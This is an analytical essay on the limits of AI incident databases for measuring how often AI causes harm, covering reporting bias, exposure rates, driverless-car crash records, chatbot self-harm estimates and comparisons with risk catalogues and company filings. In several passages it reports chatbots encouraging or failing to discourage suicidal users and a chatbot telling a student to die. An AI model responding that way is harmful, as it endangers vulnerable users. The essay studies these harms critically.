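Suppose an analyst expects ten failures and the incident database receives three reports. If one failure in ten is reported, she should have expected about one report, so failures are probably more common than she thought. If half are reported, she should have expected about five, so failures are probably rarer than she thought. Whether the three reports raise or lower her estimate depends on how many she should have expected, which depends on the reporting rate.

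If she instead ignored her prior and divided the reports by *p*, she would get 30 failures a year in the first case and 6 in the last. Each updated mean lies between the corresponding figure and her original mean of 10, because three reports are too few to outweigh her prior.

In practice she won't know *p*. If she considers 10% and 50% equally likely at the start, her new mean is about 10.5, very close to her starting mean, so she has learned very little from the reports about how often the failure happens. To learn more, she needs to know how failures become reports, including who notices them, whom those people tell and whether a journalist is interested. This process is also a causal pathway, and modelling it may improve her estimate more than waiting for a fourth report.

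### How drug regulators use reports

Medicine has combined incident reports with causal knowledge for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers tell regulators about suspected side effects, and researchers investigate whether the drug caused them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses "adverse event reporting" for AI and notes that the term is common in medicine.

The allergy drug terfenadine shows how the process can work. In 1989, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors at a naval hospital in Maryland described the first recognised case of a patient developing torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance, while taking the drug. Later reports suggested that the danger arose when terfenadine built up in the blood, for instance because the patient was taking another medicine, had liver problems or had taken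 an overdose.

Pharmacology explained the build-up. Terfenadine can block an electrical current that the heart needs to reset itself between beats. Normally the drug does no harm, because an enzyme quickly converts it into fexofenadine, which doesn't block the current. But as *Beyond Body Weight* explains, some other medicines and grapefruit juice inhibit the enzyme, which causes terfenadine to accumulate.

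Researchers tested this in small controlled studies, reviewed in *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* (Wiśniowska, Tylutki and colleagues, 2016). In a typical study, six to nine healthy volunteers took terfenadine, first alone and then with a medicine that might inhibit the enzyme. The researchers measured the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset. Terfenadine alone lengthened it by an average of 1 to 18 milliseconds, depending on the study. The average increase was 82 milliseconds when volunteers also took the antifungal drug ketoconazole, a strong inhibitor, and 1 millisecond when they took azithromycin, a weak one.

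Neither kind of evidence would have been enough by itself. The reports couldn't establish why patients' hearts were failing, and a study of nine healthy people is far too small to detect rare deaths. Researchers couldn't test every combination of drugs, so they used the reports to choose which ones to study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine, and it left the market in 1998, replaced by fexofenadine.

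Investigation can also clear a drug that would look suspicious in a database that only counted reports. In 2023 the FDA began to examine reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. FDA (2026) describes a combined analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, and a comparison of about 2.2 million people who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another diabetes medicine. Neither found an increased risk, and the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning from their labels.

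The analogy with AI is good for a product like Tessa, whose users were identifiable and had a condition that doctors could measure. It is poor in other respects. Cass changed Tessa's software after the trial, whereas terfenadine remained the same molecule. Hackers can adapt when researchers publish their results, unlike the enzyme that breaks down terfenadine. Researchers can compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, but they can't randomly assign criminals to use AI. A study of people who use voice-cloning software might also miss the harm, because the victims are the people who receive calls made with it.

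Even drug regulators don't treat raw reports as reliable counts. *Torsade de pointes and systemic azole antifungal agents* warns that the international reports it analysed are vulnerable to underreporting and bias, and that the drug is more likely to have caused the reaction in some cases than in others.

### Models that inherit a bias

A model built from biased reports is likely to be biased too. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a way to score the risks of AI systems in use, and uses the most frequently cited types of incident in the AIID as an empirical basis for its scores. Harms that don't interest journalists will therefore tend to look less important, even if they are common. The framework also draws on the OECD's monitor to cover underreported risks in areas such as education and healthcare. This may help a little, but the monitor also relies on news articles.

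Rodriguez and colleagues have a similar difficulty. Google can observe people who use Gemini, but it can see much less of what a hacker does with an open model on a private computer. If such hackers use AI at different stages of an attack than Gemini users do, the 12,000 attempts will give the wrong impression of where AI helps most. Other industry sources have biases too. Jackson and colleagues point out that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products.

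Bayesian updating doesn't remove the bias, and more data can make the estimate worse. Suppose the failure in the earlier example really happens 10 times a year and one in ten reaches the database, but the modeller assumes that half do. After ten years she will have about ten reports. Her estimate will be 2.3 failures a year, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.5. This is much further from the true rate of 10 than her initial estimate was, yet she will be much more confident in it.

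The usual remedy is to combine several sources. This works only if their biases differ, and it can't recover information that nobody recorded. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants noted that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't mention whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. Attacks without AI will also become harder to find as more criminals use AI, so modellers will gradually lose the baseline for measuring its effect.

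### Using the same data twice

A model will usually fit the incidents used to build it. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their seven types of attack partly because they were common in past incidents. Finding that most of those incidents fall into the seven types would show that the researchers sorted them competently, but it wouldn't test whether the framework can anticipate new attacks.

A modeller can avoid this by setting some incidents aside and using them only for testing. That is difficult when there are few incidents. It also works badly if the same newspapers reported all the incidents, because the model and the test will then share the same gaps.

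A better option is to use each new piece of evidence first to test the model and then to update it. Jackson and colleagues recommend this for new uplift studies, whose results they would compare with a model's estimates before adding them to it. The same rule would work for incidents. The modeller would write down a prediction, wait for the year's reports, record how accurate the prediction was, and then update the model.

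This rule is easy to break without noticing. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues suggest asking whether an existing model, given only earlier data, would have predicted the two AI-enabled campaigns of 2025. This is a fair test of a model finished in 2024. But they open the paper with both campaigns as evidence of how the threat has changed, so anyone who builds a network after reading it already knows what it should predict.

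## Whether incident counts show how often harm occurs

A modeller who updates an estimate with incident reports has to guess what share of harmful events reaches the database. Anyone who takes a rising incident count as proof of rising danger makes the same kind of guess without noticing. They assume that this share has stayed the same, and that people are using AI no more than before. On average, the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

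Reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Suppose people use an AI product three times as much this year as last year:

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Harmful events per million uses | 20 | 10 | Halved |
| Harmful events | 200 | 300 | Up by half |
| Share that reaches the database | 5% | 10% | Doubled |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | Tripled |

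Suppose that from one year to the next, use of an AI system triples, the risk of harm per use halves, and the share of harms that are reported doubles. Reports then triple, but total harm rises by only half. That increase still matters to whoever has to help the victims. Dividing reports by the number of uses doesn't reveal the lower risk either. There is one report per million uses in both years, so the risk seems unchanged.

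In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If editors had recorded 5% of events in both years, there would have been 15 reports this year, and dividing by exposure would have correctly shown that the risk had halved. The argument is sound, but it depends on the reporting probability staying roughly constant.

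### How a harmful event becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and an incident database:

1. **Detection:** somebody has to be able to notice the harm.
2. **Attribution:** somebody has to recognise that AI contributed. The disabled people in Arkansas who lost hours of care knew about the loss long before anyone found the error in the algorithm.
3. **Recording:** somebody has to write the event down, and the record has to survive.
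4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who is willing to report it.
5. **Capture:** the database's contributors or software have to find the report.
6. **Scope:** the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses at each filter multiply, so if 60% of events pass each of the six filters, fewer than 5% pass them all. If the rate at each filter rises to 68%, almost 10% do. Slightly better reporting at every stage can therefore double the number of incidents in a database even if the amount of harm stays the same.

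The fifth filter depends on few people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Most send in articles they happen to come across, although some search actively or use translation software. The languages they read and the outlets they follow therefore strongly affect what the database contains. The OECD's monitor searches more widely, since its supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day. But it draws on reputable international outlets, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably finds only a subset of incidents.

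Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking reply from an American chatbot to reach an incident database easily if it goes viral and the company responds. They think a biased credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English is much less likely to be recorded. They did not measure this, but their judgement fits Atherton's experience with the Kosovan press.

Fraud is one of the few areas with an estimate of how many victims complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which estimated that about 4.8% of American victims of mass-market fraud, or roughly one in 20, complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Even fewer will see their case in a newspaper. The surveys predate the spread of generative AI, so the share may be different for people who lost money to a cloned voice.

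There is good evidence that reporting of deepfakes has changed. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents from before 2019 were often reported several years late, whereas the median delay after 2021 was one day. Journalists and contributors were evidently paying more attention, so better reporting could explain at least part of the growth in recorded deepfake incidents.

Databases can also overcount incidents. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a later lawsuit or follow-up story may appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

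### Measuring incidents against the news

TIME wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. A change in any of the three quantities in the formula could have produced these trends, so they don't by themselves show whether the harms became more or less common.

The OECD has tried to adjust for the overall growth in AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. These shares help show what journalists are paying attention to, but a theme's share can fall without any decrease in harm. If privacy stories stay at 100 a month while deepfake stories increase from 100 to 300, privacy's share of the two falls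 from 50% to 25%.

In a conference presentation in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing but was stable relative to all the AI-related events its system detected. By December, the monitor's website stated that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether the rise in incidents merely reflects growing interest in AI. It can't show whether AI is safer, because it measures incidents against the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use. If journalists write twice as many stories about AI companies' share prices, incidents become a smaller share of AI news even if AI causes just as much harm as before.

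The entries also differ greatly in how much harm they cover. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor had one entry about a scammer who tried to deceive an 81-year-old man in Taiwan with AI-generated pictures. Bank staff and police intervened, and the man lost nothing. Another covered AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Each counts once in the monitor's total of about 19,660.

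### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars are unusual because incidents drawn from news reports can be compared with a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and to report how many miles the vehicles drive. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025.

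The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 collision reports. The monthly numbers were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Allowing a two-month delay for news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of events and whether it was rising. They did this separately for each series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.062. (The paper gives the number of months as 85, although the stated period contains 74.)

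Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The AIID listed no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV data included collisions in every month, so those 46 could never match. In the other 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, which is better than the overall rate but still poor.

The two series also cover different events. The DMV's reports cover collisions in California, however minor. The AIID series includes incidents from elsewhere, and some that weren't collisions at all, such as allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. This difference must account for some of the mismatch, but how much is unclear because Abraham and colleagues don't recalculate the correlation using only California collisions.

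Even a random sample of collisions would have correlated weakly with the full record, because the AIID has so few incidents. Suppose collisions average 10 a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and editors pick 6% of them at random. The expected correlation between monthly counts in the sample and the full record is only about 0.37. The low result is therefore weaker evidence of media bias than it first appears. Whatever the cause, it is strong evidence against using the AIID to follow monthly changes in risk, because the counts are too small.

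The robotaxi company Cruise is a better example of how news coverage and collisions can diverge. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions, previously six to eight a month, fell almost to zero. But the AIID series was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a spike in media coverage, though the increase was not statistically significant and incidents outside California may have contributed.

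The researchers also used the DMV's mileage data to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 AIID incidents and 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years, which would be a large improvement if it were real. However, the p-value was 0.274, so random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant. The researchers take the result to suggest that growth in driving, rather than growth in risk, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it.

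The rate also mistakenly divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. As companies expanded outside the state, incidents elsewhere would have raised the calculated rate, so the true rate could have fallen more steeply.

Mengesha and colleagues get a clearer answer from compulsory federal crash reports rather than an incident database. They counted 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but autonomous driving rose faster, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

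The 2025 crash rate is uncertain because it relies on a mileage estimate, calculated from Waymo's own mileage and its share of the industry. The estimate uses the average of two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. The crash rate would be about 4.4 with the lower figure and about 7.5 with the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement is probably real, at least for the kinds of crash that companies must report.

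### Could experts do better than the formula?

Abraham and colleagues argue that a panel of experts could still reach a sensible judgement about trends by reading the AIID's records and adding what it knows about the industry. To show how, they set aside the Tesla cases, because a human was supervising the car, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on miles driven. They picked out three turning points from the incident reports: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023.

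This is a good way to use incident reports, since the articles contain far more information than the monthly totals. But the paper doesn't test a panel. The researchers did the reasoning themselves, and because they also analysed the DMV data in the same paper, they already knew what an independent panel would have had to discover. They also assumed that the risk per mile never gets worse, which implies that more incidents must mean more driving. But whether the risk gets worse is the most important question, and the one a regulator wants answered. The researchers accept that their reasoning identifies changes in where and how much companies operate, not changes in underlying risk.

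The same team then studied deepfakes, for which there is no compulsory record. They analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. To measure exposure, they used the number of stars that users of GitHub, a software-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". By this measure, the risk jumped in March 2022, a year before the surge in the raw incident count, and stayed high for 43 months.

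The jump persisted under several changes to the statistical settings, but all of those tests kept GitHub stars as the denominator. Stars indicate how much programmers like a tool, not how many fake videos criminals make with it. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest level in the whole period. But when the researchers divided the period more finely, the adjusted risk for those months was close to its historical average, because the tools had gained so many stars. They admit they can't tell whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

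Caution about such trends can disappear quickly once the trends reach the public. Abraham and colleagues recount that an AIID blog post described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them. (Whether these responses lead people to hurt themselves is a separate question.) The calculation went as follows:

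| Step | 2024 | 2025 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly US chatbot users | 34 million in January | 243 million in December | ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users in the US |
| Users each week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.15% | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Relevant conversations in the year | 4 million | 12 million | The two rows above, added up over the year |
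| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 60% until July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's ratings of successive models |
| Harmful responses in the year | 2.4 million | 4 million | The two rows above, month by month |

Harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, but relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. Someone who looked only at the AIID would have seen matching incidents rise from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

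Incident data had almost no influence on this result, and the estimates would have been the same if both databases had been empty. Growth in users also matters less than it seems, because the harmful share for the year would still have fallen to about 40% if the number of conversations had been the same in every month of 2025. The improvement comes from OpenAI's ratings of its own models, which the researchers partly had to work out from graphs and relative figures.

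Those ratings come from conversations that OpenAI described as "challenging". A chatbot may fail 60% of difficult tests but still respond well to most ordinary users. If so, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are much too high. The downward trend could still be correct if the newer models improved on ordinary conversations by a similar proportion.

The researchers also applied the ratings to every other company's chatbots. Suppose that a third of the conversations in 2025 were with other companies' products, and that these had not improved. The harmful share for the year would then be about 42%, with about 5 million harmful responses. The trend would still be downward, but the average would hide the lack of improvement for some users. That is a realistic worry, because most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers, many of whom use companion apps such as Character.AI. Mengesha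 and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and those apps separately.

They are suitably cautious about the overall result. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in each year's harm and 1.5 in each year's exposure, they give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", in which both exposure and harm per exposure grow, 9.8%. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which isn't quite right because they calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of conversations, they overestimated harmful responses by the same proportion, and the harmful share was unaffected. Most of the uncertainty is about whether OpenAI's ratings apply to real users and to other companies.

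### Whether incidents set a minimum

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases for one purpose in their estimates, to set a "hard lower bound" on harm. They argue that the true amount can't be less than what has been recorded. This would be right if every record described a separate, confirmed harm, but some of the AIID's allegations will concern harms that did not happen or that AI did not cause.

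The self-harm search shows that a supposed minimum can be badly wrong. The researchers had a language model read each AIID record and estimate how many harms it described. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Of the twelve records for 2025, six concerned individual people, three concerned safety tests, and three were general stories. Two of the general stories accounted for nearly all of the 2025 total.

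One of those two stories was about OpenAI's announcement of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That announcement also supplied figures for the main estimate, so it can't serve as an independent check. A user who shows such signs also doesn't necessarily receive a harmful response. The other story was about chatbot characters that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers, but the number of harmful conversations can't be inferred from the number of such characters.

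In another of the team's examples, the total number of victims across 21 records of deepfake investment scams in 2025 was between 23 and 970,166. To find a reliable minimum, an analyst would have to read the records, remove duplicates and general stories, and keep only cases with good evidence. For self-harm, that leaves a handful of cases. This figure is much safer, but it is too far below the estimate of millions to constrain that estimate much.

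Knowing the minimum number of harms in each year also isn't enough to determine the trend. If there were at least two harms in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true number could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Comparing groups of people

Reports can sometimes show who suffers the most harm even when nobody knows how much harm there is. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) explains when this is possible. Its method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users.

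Suppose women over 60 make up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but submit 35% of the complaints about its lending algorithm. They appear 1.75 times as often among the complaints as among the applicants. Perhaps the algorithm treats them worse than other people, or perhaps they are more inclined to complain. The two explanations multiply:

Overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm, divided by the average number of reports per harm. If the overrepresentation is at least β and relative reporting is at most *b*, then:

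Relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

If the women submit at most 25% more complaints per harm than average, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the algorithm harms them at least 40% more often than the average applicant. The bank doesn't need to know what share of all harmed applicants complain, because that share cancels out.

To use the method, an analyst must know what share of the system's users belongs to each group, have reports from individuals about one particular system, and have some basis for choosing *b*, which the reports alone can't provide. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude catalogues of accidents such as the AIID, which focus on one-off, large-scale events. The AIID includes bus passengers, fraud victims and people whom police wrongly arrested, and nobody could say what share of "AI users" would be the right comparison for such a list.

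They tested the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They added the reports in date order and, after each report, checked 29 age and sex groups for any that appeared at least twice as often as their share of vaccinated people would predict. They set the thresholds to keep the chance of any false alarm to about 10%. Men aged 18 to 29 triggered the first alarm after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. That would have been between late February and late March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk.

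This is an impressive result for so few reports, but the researchers already knew to examine myocarditis, and the test doesn't show how an analyst would have picked it out from all the other side effects. They also had to estimate how many young men had received a vaccine, by multiplying the share of vaccinated people in the age group by the share who were male.

A group's reporting rate relative to other people's can also change once a problem becomes well known. If parents of teenagers hear about lawsuits against chatbot companies, they may become five times as likely as other people to report a harmful conversation. Even if teenagers were then overrepresented threefold in the reports, the formula would show only that their relative risk was at least 0.6, which is no evidence of extra danger. Low reporting can hide harm to people who rarely complain. If a group suffers twice the average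 rate of harm but reports each harm half as often, its share of the reports will look normal.

### Whether capable systems do more harm

Hoffmann's conclusion that a model's capability is a weak predictor of the harm it does also depends on how many systems are in use at each level of capability. Her cases do show that simple software can do serious damage, and one case like the Arkansas care algorithm is enough to refute the idea that only advanced AI is dangerous.

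The claim about prediction is much stronger, and a list of harmful events can't support it. Suppose an incident database contains these records:

| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 80 | 20 |
| Uses | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Four-fifths of the incidents in the table involve simple systems, but an advanced system is five times as likely to be involved in an incident each time somebody uses it. A researcher who sees only the incident counts would wrongly conclude that simple systems are more likely to be involved in an incident per use. The AIID doesn't record how often each kind of system is used.

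Selective news coverage can also distort comparisons of severity. Journalists may report a rude reply from a famous chatbot but overlook an obscure program that calculates benefits until it has ruined many lives. The database would then contain many trivial incidents involving advanced systems and mostly serious ones involving simple systems. Capability would seem unrelated to severity, or even seem to reduce it, although the pattern came entirely from what journalists chose to cover.

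Hoffmann may still be right. In OpenAI's self-harm tests, its newer models gave far fewer harmful responses than older ones, so greater capability doesn't always bring more harm per conversation. But OpenAI had been working to improve those responses, so it is hard to separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. A proper test would compare systems of different capability that do the same job, count how often people use each one, and apply the same rules for reporting harm.

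## Which harms each approach misses

Counting uses as well as incidents can correct a harm rate, but it can't reveal a kind of harm that never enters the database. Pathway models also leave out steps that the modellers never thought of. To find such gaps, several groups of researchers have compared incident records with lists of risks compiled by others.

### Risks on paper and harms in the news

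*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers report, the risks that researchers describe, and the harms recorded in 869 AIID incidents. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documentation that people attach to AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which holds 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The language model GPT-4o extracted the risks from the cards and sorted them and the incidents into the repository's seven categories.

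The table compares the three sources on four of the seven categories:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37%, compared with 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents.

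This conclusion is hard to accept in the case of researchers, because they devoted about one in six of their entries to malicious use and the gap is only five percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the labelling, since humans sorted the researchers' risks and GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' list, it labelled 32 risks (about 3% of the list) as malicious use that humans had filed elsewhere.

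Rao and colleagues treat the opposite gap differently. Researchers mention socioeconomic and environmental harm far more often than it appears in incidents, and Rao and colleagues call this forward-looking because such harm takes longer to appear and journalists are less likely to report it. That is a good reason to distrust the incident shares in general, since leaving slow harms out of a database makes every other category's share too high. Suppose editors recorded 100 incidents, 22 of them malicious, and missed another 29 that involved no malice. The true share of malicious incidents would be 22 out of 129, or 17%, the same as the researchers' figure. The recorded malicious share could also be too low, since most fraud victims never complain to anyone official.

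A risk's share of mentions isn't its probability either. A researcher who thinks fraud is by far the most common harm may still list it once alongside nine other risks. Developers also copy from each other when they write model cards. Rao and colleagues counted 37,401 mentions, but only 2,863 distinct risks remained after they removed duplicates and merged similar entries.

The comparison also cannot show whether causal pathway models overlook fraud, because a list of risks is not a causal model. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues rightly criticize this warning because realistic faces could lead to many different harms. A causal pathway would include the steps that lead to a particular harm, such as somebody making a video of a famous investor, buying an advertisement on a social network, and persuading a viewer to send money. SaferAI's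 models of cyberattacks begin with a criminal, so they include malicious use.

The finding about developers is stronger, because GPT-4o labelled both the cards and the incidents, and the difference between 4% and 22% is large. But in most of the cards with a risk section, the developer had left the template unfilled. Only 9,668 of the 461,181 cards listed an actual risk, so the typical developer's view of fraud is unknown.

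### What developers worry about

Asking developers directly gives a somewhat different picture. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that others have trained, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 AIID incidents by the concerns raised in the interviews. One incident could fall under several concerns.

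| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Average importance in survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
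| Problems in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Poor data management | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The interviews partly support this, since few participants raised it. In the survey, however, malicious use scored higher than harmful output or unreliability, though the highest and lowest scores differed by only about a third of a point. When asked, developers apparently agree that malicious use matters, but many don't bring it up themselves.

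The last four rows show a gap in the database. Developers gave three of the four data concerns their highest scores, yet these account for few incidents. A journalist can report that a hiring tool rejects women, but seldom knows which training records caused this. Because developers see the start of the causal chain and journalists see the end, the same failure may appear under "fine-tuning data" in an interview and "biased output" in an incident record. The low number of incidents therefore doesn't mean that developers worry too much about data.

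The study can't show whether developers overlook slow or indirect harm. When interviewees brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered them back towards concrete technical failures. This was reasonable for a study of such failures, but it left those worries out of the list of concerns and so out of the comparison with incidents.

### What companies tell investors

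A list's contents also depend on its purpose. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file reports describing the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these reports with incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They found 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether those reports mentioned that type of risk.

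Company filings mentioned no matching risk for half of the incidents. That share was 33% for system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security flaws. It was 98% for "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to the information people rely on, and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that its parent company Alphabet had already disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings mentioned no matching risk before or afterwards.

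The likely reason is that investors care about lawsuits. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue, but hardly anyone has a claim against the company if a whole country's search results get worse. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies had not disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved third parties or users misusing the system, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

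Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the pattern could arise simply because some companies disclose more types of risk than others. They shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29% of the social system harms in advance on average, compared with 1% in the real data.

The study infers the financial motive, because it could observe companies' disclosures but not their costs. Its matching was also generous to companies, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The true share of incidents that filings describe adequately is therefore lower than reported. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

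The overall share of harms that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as they wrote more about AI. But since 2024 they have missed 96% of social system harms. People leave risks off a list for many reasons besides ignorance. Alphabet, for example, presumably knew about disinformation when it left it out. This weakens any argument that infers a blind spot from a list alone.

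### Slow and diffuse harm

Incident databases omit some harms because of how they define an incident. Li and colleagues note that both the AIID and AIAAIC collect single events, so harm that accumulates over months or years rarely appears. Hoffmann gives three examples: AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The companion graph has arrows for the effect on relationships, but a database editor would struggle to assign that effect a date.

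Harm that builds slowly usually enters a database only if it ends in disaster. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children. In one, a 14-year-old developed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers classified the harm as loss of life. They note that no single message had to cross a safety threshold for the relationship to end badly, so a test that checks replies one at a time could miss the danger. A database is also unlikely to include a child who became just as attached but only grew lonelier.

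Work is an important test because many people expect AI to affect it. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) looked for harm to workers in two databases in August 2024. The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "unemployment", read the results, and judged that 57 concerned AI's effect on labour. Searching for "unemployment" returned only four of them. "Scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant.

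The OECD's monitor has a label for workers, and Ledford found 600 American incidents under it from January 2023 onwards. But the label covers both people whose jobs AI changes and people who build AI. The monitor also classed 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. The figure was 70% in arts and entertainment. Ledford thinks the monitor probably overrepresents that industry because it relies on the news, which covered the Hollywood strikes heavily.

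Ledford also uses an eating-disorder helpline to show what the AIID's categories miss. An annotator can record a system's task as "chatbot", but this leaves out the emotional labour of helpline work. Similarly, Tessa's record lists people with eating disorders as the harmed party but does not mention the people who had worked on NEDA's helpline.

Ledford concludes that the two databases are not detailed and reliable enough to support policies that protect workers. That seems right, though the data is now more than two years old and a keyword search will have missed some cases. Better labels would make the existing cases easier to find but wouldn't help much with gradual job losses, because a company that stops replacing staff who leave may never do anything a journalist could report as an incident. A survey of employment by occupation would be a better source for these losses.

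### Harm that nobody connects with AI

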